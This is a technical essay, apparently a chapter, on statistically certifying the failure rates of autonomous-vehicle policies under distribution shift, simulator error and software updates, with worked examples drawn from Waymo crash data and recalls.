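The divergence is the penalty for reusing the data. The network that memorised the slippery patches on 3,000 training roads passed on all of those roads and failed on nearly 5% of new ones. For the bound to cover that failure rate, the divergence would have to be at least about 140. The theorem therefore guarantees, with 95% confidence, that memorising on this scale would incur a large penalty.

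PAC-Bayes bounds also depend on how the training data were generated, as *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses in its review of their use in robotics. The standard version requires independent environments, so 100 maps with 30 runs each count as N = 100. The bound is then at least 5.8%, even if the divergence term is zero. The certificate covers the average over policies drawn from P, so a network that a company draws once and installs in every vehicle may be worse than that average.

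For a policy that trains in simulation, where new roads are easy to generate, a fresh test gives a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes and is easier to check. PAC-Bayes is more useful when environments are scarce, for example when each one is a surveyed stretch of real road and setting some aside for testing would leave too few for training.

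## Carrying a bound from the test conditions to the road

A test on new environments certifies a policy for the conditions the testers sampled, and road conditions can differ from those in three ways. Wet trips may be more common in service than in the test. A simulated tyre may grip better than a real one on the same wet asphalt. Traffic also polishes asphalt over the years, so a bound that held when the vehicle entered service may no longer hold two winters later. If only the frequencies differ, testers can correct for the difference by calculation. They can find simulator errors only through real runs, and changes in the road over time make every correction go out of date.

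### The same conditions in different proportions

The density ratio w(x) is the density of condition x on the road divided by its density in the test. If the policy is equally likely to fail in condition x in both places, its failure probability on the road is

E_test[w(X) · 1(fail)]

where 1(fail) is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. Testers can estimate this by adding up the ratios of the failed test runs and dividing by the total number of runs. The arithmetic is that of importance sampling, except that nobody chose the test conditions to make failures common.

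The policy from the earlier example fails in one in 10,000 dry scenarios and one in 100 wet ones. A test of 10,000 scenarios, 5% of them wet, produces about one dry failure and five wet ones, a rate of 0.06%. For a town where 30% of scenarios are wet, each wet failure has a weight of 6 and each dry one a weight of 0.74. The weighted rate is 0.31%, which is correct for that town.

Reweighting a test without failures gives an estimate of zero, so the testers need a bound instead. The clean-test bound for 10,000 scenarios is 0.03%, and no scenario is more than six times as common in the town as in the test, so the failure probability in the town is at most 0.18%. The weighted-run bound that Dietrich and colleagues adapted would give about 0.52% for the same data. If the testers made half of their scenarios wet, the ratio for the town would be at most 1.4, which would lower the clean-test bound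 for the town to 0.042%. The ratio would not exceed 2 for any other mixture of wet and dry scenarios.

The calculation needs the town's share of wet scenarios, which is itself an estimate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) deals with a similar product, the rate of a triggering condition times the probability that the trigger leads to hazardous behaviour. According to the paper, each factor can have its own confidence level, and if their error probabilities are α₁ and α₂, the bound on the product holds with confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). However, the result may be biased unless the engineers can show that the data sets are equivalent. If "wet" meant a film of water in the test but means standing water in the town, the failure rate measured in wet test scenarios does not apply in the town.

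Reweighting fails for conditions that the test did not contain. Suppose 1% of the town's trips meet ice and none of the test trips did. The density ratio for ice is infinite, but no test run has that weight, so the weighted estimate leaves ice out. Without further evidence, the testers have to assume that every icy trip fails, which adds 0.01 to the bound. To avoid this assumption, they can test on ice or exclude it from the operational design domain. Such a gap is easy to spot in a list of weather classes but much harder to spot when conditions have hundreds of variables. Engineers then often estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell road records from test records, and the classifier is least reliable where it has few test records.

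### When the change is unknown but limited

Testers who don't know the density ratio may still assume that road conditions are close to test conditions. This assumption defines an ambiguity set, and the bound must hold for every distribution in it. Let p be the failure probability in the test conditions.

The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Failure is one such event, so if the distance is at most D, the failure probability on the road is at most p + D.

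The chi-squared divergence, C, is the average of (w − 1)² over the test conditions. Since w − 1 averages zero, the increase in failure probability is

E_test[(w − 1)(1(fail) − p)] ≤ √(C p(1 − p))

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because 1(fail) has variance p(1 − p). If the density ratio is at most M, the failure probability on the road is at most Mp.

| Assumption about the road | Bound on the road if p = 0.001 | Limit needed to keep the road below 0.002 |
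|---|---|---|
| Total-variation distance at most 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 0.1 | about 0.011 | about 0.001 |
| Density ratio at most 3 | 0.003 | 2 |

These bounds cannot be improved without more assumptions. A total-variation distance of 0.01 allows one trip in a hundred to change from safe to failing. A chi-squared divergence of 0.1 allows the failing conditions to become 11 times as common while all other conditions become 1% rarer. In practice p is unknown, so testers use its upper confidence bound in the formula.

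The measures give different bounds even for a small change on the wet road. Suppose mean friction is 0.48 instead of 0.50. The probability that friction at a single point is below 0.25 then rises from 0.0009 to 0.0020. The total-variation distance between the two friction distributions is about 0.10, so the first formula gives a bound of 0.10 on the failure probability. The chi-squared divergence is about 0.065, which gives a bound of 0.0085. The density ratio is 2.1 at a friction of 0.25 and reaches 4.6 at zero, so the third formula gives a bound of 0.0041.

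A limit on the density ratio is therefore usable for rare failures, while the other two mostly are not. The limit multiplies the failure probability, whereas a total-variation distance adds to it. An addition that would be negligible for a policy that fails in 20% of runs would far exceed the failure rate of one that fails in 0.1%. The limit also needs to hold only in the conditions where the policy fails, although testers seldom know all of these.

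None of the three assumptions is easy to check. Testers can sort trips into classes and compare the shares of each class, but this gives only a lower limit on the total-variation distance, because two towns with equal shares of wet trips may differ in water depth. Estimating the share of even a single class to within 0.001 takes about a million trips if that class makes up half of all trips. The chi-squared divergence has the same problem and depends more heavily on rare conditions, where data are scarcest.

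A high density ratio can also go unnoticed within a class, but engineers can use rain gauges, traffic counts and surveys of road surfaces to argue for a limit on the ratio in each class. If twenty years of records show that the wettest year had twice the average number of wet hours, a limit of 3 for wet trips leaves some margin. An error of 20% in that limit changes the bound by 20%, while an error of 0.001 in the total-variation distance can double it. The engineers still have to assume that conditions within each class are alike. Finer classes make this more plausible but leave fewer tests in each.

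### A simulator that behaves unlike the road

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, defines the simulation-to-reality gap as the difference between something simulated or synthetic and its real counterpart. It separates this gap from non-determinism, in which the same simulation gives different results when repeated. Non-determinism makes the gap harder to measure, but a repeatable simulator can still be wrong. Reweighting the test conditions does not correct for the gap, because the same conditions lead to different outcomes in simulation and on the road.

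A test can also combine real and simulated parts. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation, a vehicle in the loop, mixed reality and real driving, using hundreds of tests with matching road layouts and obstacles. Putting a real vehicle into the loop replaces the simulated steering and brakes with real ones, but does not reproduce real sensor noise or changes in lighting.

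Vincent and colleagues calculate how simulator error changes the confidence level. Suppose the policy fails slightly more than once in 1,000 real trips but only once in 2,000 simulated ones. A simulated test of 2,995 runs then has a 22% chance of producing no failures and falsely certifying the policy, so the real confidence is 78% instead of 95%. If the simulated rate is one in 5,000, the confidence falls to about 45%.

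Their remedy is to assume that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, and to add α to the usual bound. With α = 0.0005, certifying a real failure rate of at most 0.001 takes 5,990 simulated runs without a failure. They tested this by varying the noise in a simulated four-legged robot's starting position, and the adjusted bounds held with their stated confidence whenever the shift stayed within α.

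Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that α may be hard to specify. For rare failures the problem is nearly circular, because anyone who could show from data that α is at most 0.0005 would already have a good bound on the real failure probability. Curcio and colleagues suggest gauging a policy's quality before deployment by the size of the region in which it passes verification. That may help an engineer choose between policies, but it does not give a value for α.

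### Pairing simulated runs with real ones

Recent methods estimate the simulator's error by running some scenarios both in simulation and on the road. One of them uses control variates. Let F be the result of a real run and G the result of simulating the same scenario. With n pairs and k further simulations, the estimate of the average real result is

mean of (F − βG) over the pairs + β × mean of G over the further simulations

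A constant error in the simulator cancels, because it enters the two terms with opposite signs. With the best choice of β, the variance is

(Var(F) / n) (1 − ρ² k / (k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied this to real driving at intersections, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For the average closest distance to another vehicle, 138 real drives with paired simulations and 781 further simulations were as precise as 807 real drives. The correlation in that case was 0.995.

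The saving disappears when the simulator predicts poorly. In a test of how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and the variance hardly changed. A correction fitted to 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62. Luo and colleagues report that matching the result without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but this figure excludes the 50 pairs they used for fitting. With those included, 195 paired runs are equivalent to 200 real ones.

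Prediction-powered inference starts from the simulated average and corrects it by the average difference between real and simulated results in the pairs. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combined this method with a betting method that gives valid confidence intervals for any number of runs. They tested policies that control a robot arm picking up objects.

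| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | about −0.05 | none |

In the first case, 60 paired objects and 700 further simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulations would have helped little, because the 60 pairs limit how precisely one can estimate the simulator's error. The theorem also requires the paired and further scenarios to come from the same distribution. The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the further simulations used models from a public library, so the distributions matched only approximately.

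Badithela and colleagues caution against the control-variate intervals in *Sim2Val*, which rely on a variance estimated from the pairs. With few pairs, that estimate can be too low, and in their experiments coverage could get worse as they added simulations.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), by some of the *Sim2Val* researchers, removes the need for pairs. It trains a network to predict a policy's result from a description of the scenario, then corrects the network's average error with real results. In one study, the researchers trained a planner on US recordings and evaluated it on German ones, measuring how far its planned position was from the recorded position after three seconds. Using earlier US results and 86,848 unevaluated German scenes reduced the variance of the estimate by 15–20%, so the same precision would take about 15–20% fewer German evaluations. The US data serve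 only to train the predictor. Every scene used in the estimate itself has to come from Germany, because otherwise the correction would remove the wrong error.

All these savings concern averages of quantities that vary in every run or fail often, and the researchers behind *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* leave the tails to future work. For rare failures, a simple inequality shows what pairing can do:

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real run fails but its simulation passes)

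Running many simulations can tightly bound the first term. Bounding the second requires real runs, and if n pairs contain no such case, its 95% upper bound is about 3/n. Certifying a failure rate of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 real runs, however good the simulator is.

Pairing does give a good policy a better chance of passing. Suppose a policy fails once in 5,000 trips, both on the road and in simulation, and the simulator predicts nine out of ten real failures. A million simulations would typically bound the simulated failure rate at 0.00025 with 99.9% confidence. To pass, the policy then needs about 4,020 pairs with no unpredicted failure, which it has a 92% chance of achieving. A test on the road alone needs about 7,750 runs, with three failures allowed, to give it a similar chance.

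### Holding out whole regions

Results from familiar streets can also make a policy or a map look better than it will be elsewhere. Suppose a survey team measures friction every 10 m along the wet road and sets aside a random fifth of the readings to check its map. Most of those readings have both neighbours in the data used to build the map. With L = 50 m and exact readings, the model can predict the missing value from those two neighbours alone with a standard error of about 0.002. On a road the team never visited, the model can predict only the mean, with a standard error of 0.08, so the random split makes the map look about 35 times as accurate as it will be there.

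Ecologists have measured this effect on real data. In 2020 Pierre Ploton and colleagues mapped forest biomass in central Africa with a model that seemed to explain more than half of the variation when they tested it on randomly held-out plots, but almost none when they held out whole areas.

Learned policies raise the same problem. If engineers have 30 runs on each of 100 maps and set aside a random fifth of the runs for testing, nearly every map will appear in both the training and test sets. A network that has memorised the slippery patches will then pass the test and fail on new roads. The engineers need to set aside whole maps, with a gap between training and test areas. On the example road, the correlation between friction at two points falls to about 0.01 when they are 150 m apart, but a shower can cover a whole city and a road authority may use the same asphalt throughout a county.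 The areas have to be large enough that training and test roads do not share these conditions, and the test should also include days when nobody collected training data.

The sample size is then the number of regions. If a policy meets its target in all of ten test cities, the 95% upper bound on the share of new cities where it would miss the target is 25.9%, even if the result within each city is certain. This bound assumes that the ten cities are a random sample of those the certificate will cover. A developer who tests only in the cities with the widest streets learns little about how the policy would perform in the others.

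Many engineers train on nine regions and test on the tenth, repeating this until each region has served as the test. This produces ten different policies, so it measures how well the training method generalises. To certify the policy that will go into the vehicles, the engineers must leave some regions unused until they have frozen that policy.

### Conditions that drift over time

Lee and colleagues' braking filter used conformal prediction, which also has versions designed for changing conditions. The basic fact behind the method, as stated in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), is that if N past scores and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the next score is at or below the kth smallest past score with probability at least k/(N + 1). For example, if an operator scores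 each trip by how far friction fell below its mean, and the scores are exchangeable, the largest score from 999 trips bounds the next one with probability at least 99.9%.

As with that filter, the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of past trips. For about 37% of sets of 999 trips, more than one in 1,000 later trips will exceed the bound. Drift is a further problem because scores from last summer are no longer exchangeable with a score from this winter.

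#### Weighted conformal prediction

Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee when the frequencies change and the density ratio is known. Their method weights each past score in proportion to its density ratio and assigns the next trip's weight to an infinitely bad score. The bound is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches the required share of the total.

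Suppose the operator has records of 5,000 trips from a period when 5% of trips were wet, and 30% are wet now. A wet trip has a weight of 6 out of a total of about 5,006, or 0.12%. This exceeds the permitted 0.1%, so the method gives no finite bound for a wet trip. It would give one with 10,000 past trips. The guarantee is again an average, here over past records and over wet and dry trips together, so the 99.9% may not hold for wet trips alone.

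If the ratio is unknown, the operator can give recent trips more weight than old ones. Barber and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for independent trips, the coverage lost is at most twice the weighted average of the total-variation distances between past trips and the next one. An average distance of 0.005 could raise an error probability from 0.001 to 0.011. The same problem made total-variation bounds useless for rare failures.

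#### Adaptive conformal prediction

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that needs no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the permitted error rate after every trip:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − missₜ)

Here ε is the target share of misses, γ is a step size, and missₜ is 1 if the score exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next bound stricter, and a success relaxes it slightly. Over T trips, the share of misses differs from ε by at most about 1/(γT), however the weather changes. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.01, it takes about 100,000 trips to guarantee a share within 0.001 of the target.

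A bound on the long-run average miss rate does not bound the risk on the next trip. If heavy rain falls on 1% of trips and all the misses happen then, a vehicle can meet a target of one miss in 1,000 trips while missing on one rainy trip in ten. The method also corrects itself only after a miss, which is acceptable if the vehicle just brakes a little later than planned but not if it leaves the road.

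Feldman and colleagues avoid dependence over time by taking only one state from each unsafe run, the state at which a human observer stopped it. They use these states to build a drone warning system that misses at most a chosen share of unsafe runs. They note that conformal prediction methods for time series give somewhat weaker guarantees. Their own guarantee also holds only on average, and it requires future unsafe runs to resemble the recorded ones.

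### Treating a broken bound as evidence of change

An operator can also use the certificate to detect that conditions have changed. In *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2022), Farid, Veer and Majumdar train a policy with a PAC-Bayes bound on its performance. If the policy does worse than the bound in new environments, they treat this as evidence that the environments come from a different distribution. A detector that compares camera images might react to a change in the colour of the buildings, but this method raises an alarm only if the change makes the policy perform worse. They published an extended version with Divyanshu Pachisia, *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts With Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2025).

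To test a certified failure probability of 0.001, the operator counts failures on the road and calculates how likely at least that many would be if the rate were 0.001. If that probability is below 5%, the operator raises an alarm. The number of trips needed depends on how far the failure rate on the road exceeds 0.001.

| Failure probability on the road | Trips for about an 80% chance of an alarm | Failures that trigger it |
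|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | about 9,000 | 15 |
| 0.003 | about 2,600 | 6 |
| 0.01 | about 300 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 1 |

The test detects a drastic change within a few trips but needs thousands to detect a doubling of the failure rate. These figures assume independent trips and a number of trips fixed in advance. An operator who checks after every trip needs an anytime-valid test, such as the betting method. The certificate may also have been wrong from the start, so with a 95% certificate and a 5% alarm threshold, the chance of an alarm when conditions have not changed can be as high as about 10%.

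Tracking more common events gives an earlier warning. If one trip in 20 normally includes hard braking, a 50% increase in that rate can be detected after about 540 trips with the same error rates. But hard braking is only an indirect sign of policy failure. Drivers ahead may have become more erratic without making the policy fail more often, or the road may have become so slippery that braking never registers as hard.

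## Using road miles to check and renew the bound

Once a policy is in service, every mile it drives tests it under real conditions, so the operator doesn't have to correct for a simulator's errors or for a test that sampled the wrong weather. But serious failures are so rare that even a large fleet needs years of driving to bound their rate, and the software seldom stays the same for that long.

### How far a fleet must drive

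In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show a rate no worse than that. The answer follows from the clean-test bound for rates, −ln δ / T. At 95% confidence,

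T = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years without a death to show a death rate no worse than that of human drivers. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, requires observing about 96 deaths, which a fleet as safe as human drivers would reach after 8.8 billion miles. Bounding the rate of less severe events takes far less driving. Drivers and police reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a rate no worse than that.

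In 2016 the leading developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles. The driving system of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to a document NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, issued when it opened an investigation that October. At that pace, the system would reach 275 million miles in the spring of 2027.

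The calculation also requires that nobody die over that distance. A death counts even if another driver caused it, since the human figure includes such deaths. A single death raises the required distance to 435 million miles. Even a fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate has only a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

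Software engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before it arose with cars. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight software that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours. Showing that software meets this limit at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system.

They also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from debugging, where the time between failures grows as engineers remove faults, but this would mean predicting failure rates far below any the engineers had observed. The other is to run several independently written programs and multiply their failure probabilities. If a car's camera and lidar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, the product is one in 100 million. But heavy rain degrades both sensors, and showing that they almost never miss the same pedestrian takes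 as much testing as showing the combined rate directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year with a Bayesian argument. Suppose that an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, represented by a flat prior, and sees a system run for a time T without failing. The probability that it survives a further time t is then

T / (T + t)

For t = T this is one half, so a fleet that has driven 50 million miles without a death has about an even chance of driving another 50 million without one. An assessor who claims a much higher chance must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

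The argument is less discouraging for cars than for aircraft because the targets are less extreme and the fleets are large. Showing that a policy meets the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes about 30 million hours without a death. Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If each drove ten hours a day, the fleet would cover those hours in about 22 months, but the policy would have to stay unchanged throughout.

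### What 50 million driverless miles show

Crashes that drivers would report to the police already happen often enough to count. The main independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It compares Waymo's driverless vehicles with human drivers from 2021 to 2024.

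Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contacts, but human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, counting "maybe" as yes. This left 64 crashes involving Waymo vehicles operating without a human driver.

| Area | Waymo miles (million) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
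|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall ratio is 0.25 to 0.40, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The Austin figure comes from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The preprint gives 3% because it compares rounded rates.

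Waymo's crash rate depends heavily on the definition of a crash. Counting only the 25 crashes that the researchers were sure about gives a rate of 0.50 per million miles. Counting all 372 reported crashes of its driverless vehicles in the sample gives 7.4, which is well above the human figure, but that comparison would be unfair because the 372 include minor contacts that people don't report.

#### What the pooled rate hides

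Pooled rates can mislead if Waymo and human drivers drive in different places. Phoenix accounts for 56% of Waymo's miles but 43% of the human miles. Applying each area's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there gives 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is still 67% fewer, so the mix of cities does not explain the overall result.

The pooled rate does not show how much the evidence varies between cities. In San Francisco, the 95% interval, based on 25 crashes, runs from 58% to only 4% below the human rate. In Austin, it runs from about one-eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 crashes over the same distance in Austin, so even zero crashes there would not have shown at 95% confidence that Waymo was safer.

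Some of the differences may come from the human data. Arizona's police record crashes with damage above $300, while California and Texas use $1,000, which raises the human crash rate in Phoenix. In San Francisco, the official estimate of human mileage jumped by 29% in 2024. Waymo's 2024 crash rate there was 31% below the human rate for 2024 but 48% below the human rate for 2023. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in reporting, but found that it made little difference to their overall conclusions.

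The human and Waymo figures are also only roughly matched by place. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo did not operate. Both sets of figures leave out freeways, but almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that Waymo drove more on slow streets, which would make serious crashes less likely however good or bad the policy was.

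The researchers also lacked mileage by weather or light. Two of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads. If 1% of its miles were on wet roads, the wet-road rate would be 4 crashes per million miles, three times the dry rate. If 5% were, it would be 0.8, below the dry rate. The study therefore cannot support a failure-rate bound for the wet road in the worked example.

The Waymo data included no fatal crashes. Human drivers in these areas had 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles, so they would have averaged 1.1 over 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

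#### A record of the whole system

The figures describe a service that combines a learned policy with maps, operating restrictions and remote staff. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo vehicle stopped behind a school bus, then drove on because a remote worker had wrongly confirmed that no children were present. A bound on the policy alone would have to separate remote workers' errors from the policy's own and include cases where remote staff prevented a failure.

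Other road users also affect the crash record. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo vehicle was definitely or possibly the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. About half of the Waymo vehicles were empty when they crashed, which partly explains why Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate.

Head Topics reports that Waymo, in its latest comparison, calculates its rate of serious-injury crashes to be 95% below that of human drivers. This figure covers rarer and more severe crashes than the institute's 68%, so it neither confirms nor contradicts it. The institute also relied on Waymo for the mileage, and it could not compute rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

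### Combining the record with earlier evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, can combine the road record with evidence from before deployment. Suppose simulations and reviews give the assessor confidence θ that the death rate is at most ε, and the target is a higher rate, λ. The assessor has no further opinion, so the method finds the prior consistent with this belief that gives the least confidence in meeting the target after T miles without a death.

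That prior puts all of the favourable probability at ε, because a lower rate would make a clean record more likely. It puts the rest just above λ, because a clean record would count more strongly against a much higher rate. The confidence that the policy meets its target is then at least

θ exp(−εT) / (θ exp(−εT) + (1 − θ) exp(−λT))

To reach 95% confidence, the fleet must drive

T = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (λ − ε)

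Let λ be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most ε | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

The method saves driving only for an assessor who already has good reason to trust the policy. At 50% prior confidence, it requires more miles than Kalra and Paddock's calculation. As the last row shows, an assessor who overrates the simulations can certify the policy without any road evidence.

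If a death occurs, the assessor must also state a lowest credible rate. Otherwise the least favourable prior could put all the favourable probability at a rate of zero, which the death would rule out. If the lowest credible rate is a hundredth of the human rate and θ is 90%, a single death raises the required distance from 76 million to about 496 million miles.

### When the mix of conditions changes

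Both calculations so far assume a single failure rate. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) gives each driving condition its own rate, and treats both the rates and the share of driving in each condition as uncertain. The miles driven in each condition update the estimated shares, and the miles and failures together update that condition's rate. The overall failure rate is the average of these rates, weighted by the shares.

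Suppose the operator of the wet-road vehicle counts a failure whenever the tyres deliver less braking than the policy commands, and records 9 failures in 950,000 dry miles and 4 in 50,000 wet miles. With a flat prior on the failure rate in each condition, the expected rate is (9 + 1)/950,000, or about 10.5 per million dry miles, and (4 + 1)/50,000, or 100 per million wet miles.

| Share of miles that are wet | Expected failures per million miles | Standard deviation |
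|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 4 |
| 30% | 37 | 14 |

Moving to a wetter town more than doubles the expected rate. The uncertainty grows even more, because the new rate is estimated mainly from four wet-road failures. A model with a single rate would predict about 14 failures per million miles in both towns. If the vehicle then failed 37 times per million miles in the wetter town, the operator would wrongly conclude that the policy had deteriorated.

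Popov proposes that each vehicle use the whole fleet's data to estimate the failure rates but its own driving to estimate the mix of conditions it drives in. In his invented example, five vehicles each drive 100 miles without an accident across five kinds of conditions. One drives 45 of its miles in the most dangerous kind. Based on its own data, its expected accident probability rises from 0.23% to 0.30% per mile despite the clean record, because it now appears to drive in dangerous conditions more often. With the fleet's data, the estimate is about 0.26%. The fleet average would hide the extra risk to that vehicle's passengers.

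The model treats the failure rates in different conditions as independent, although one fault may cause failures in several conditions. Popov shows that positive dependence between the rates makes high overall rates more likely. He also found no public accident database in the United States, Britain or Germany with enough detail to test the method.

The standard version is also likely to understate the uncertainty about the weather. After a million miles it would estimate the wet share at 5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 percentage points, because it treats every mile as an independent draw. But cars in the same city drive through the same showers, and a year of driving samples only one year's weather.

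Popov's model handles changing conditions better than methods that assume a single failure rate, including conservative Bayesian inference, and he considers it superior to all of them. However, it needs a full prior for every condition, while the conservative method needs only one or two statements of belief.

### Whether old miles count after an update

Waymo's encounters with school buses show how an update can undermine earlier evidence. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), Waymo traced this to software it released on 20 August and deployed widely in mid-September.

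The vehicles had long had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it could now classify a waiting vehicle as blocking the bus and make it drive on. This behaviour had not appeared before that release, so the 100 million miles up to July 2025 were no evidence against it. Engineers who discounted old evidence only for the feature they had changed would have missed the problem, because the fault arose in a different feature that used the new predictions.

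Waymo knew of 12 police citations but no collisions, so comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers would not have revealed the fault.

#### A remedy in doubt

Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and said it believed they now performed better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month after the update. By January it had counted 24 in all (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining incidents that occurred there on 12 and 14 January.

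In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. In its filing, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

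The fix could have lowered the failure rate even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the later period lasted about fifty weeks. If the fleet met the same number of school buses each week, an unchanged failure rate would have put about 85% of the incidents in the later period, and a smaller share would mean that the rate had fallen. School holidays, a growing fleet and closer attention from school districts complicate the comparison.

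The incidents do show that the fix did not eliminate the behaviour, or that the behaviour had more than one cause. The remote worker's mistake in January was one. Waymo's months without a citation are encouraging, but counting from just after the last citation makes a record look better than counting from a date chosen in advance. Police also don't see every violation. Judging the fix would require knowing how many stopped school buses the vehicles met before and after it, and those figures are missing.

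#### Earning a new bound for each version

If miles driven by earlier versions didn't count, no version would ever drive enough to support a useful bound on its death rate. The faulty software ran for at most eleven weeks between its release and the start of the fix, which is 22 million miles at two million miles a week. Even without a death, those miles would support only a 95% upper bound of 13.6 deaths per 100 million miles, about 12 times the human rate.

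Developers can recheck the rates of more common events for each new version. Suppose that human drivers have 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles and a new version has 1.28. After two million miles, which the fleet drives in a week, there would be about a 74% chance of showing at 95% confidence that the new version's rate is below the human rate. This requires quick and consistent scoring, but Teoh and colleagues consider their own method of reading crash accounts by hand unsustainable as fleets grow.

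For rarer failures, engineers can run both versions through the same scenarios and use the inequality

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(new version fails where the old one passes)

One way to renew a bound of 0.001 per trip is to show with 97.5% confidence that each term is at most 0.0005. For the second term, this takes 7,376 fresh scenarios with no new failure. The scenarios must match the conditions in use, and other road users must react to what the new version does, so a recorded cyclist who follows the same path whatever the vehicle does makes a poor test.

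For a new city, Popov's model can combine the fleet's failure rate in each condition with the mix of conditions expected there, but it cannot estimate failure rates for conditions or types of road the fleet has not encountered. The institute's data excluded freeways, so its 68% figure does not apply to them. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after its vehicles entered active construction zones, and the company stopped driving on freeways throughout the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* states that Waymo had already installed an earlier construction-zone remedy on all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

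### A procedure for renewal

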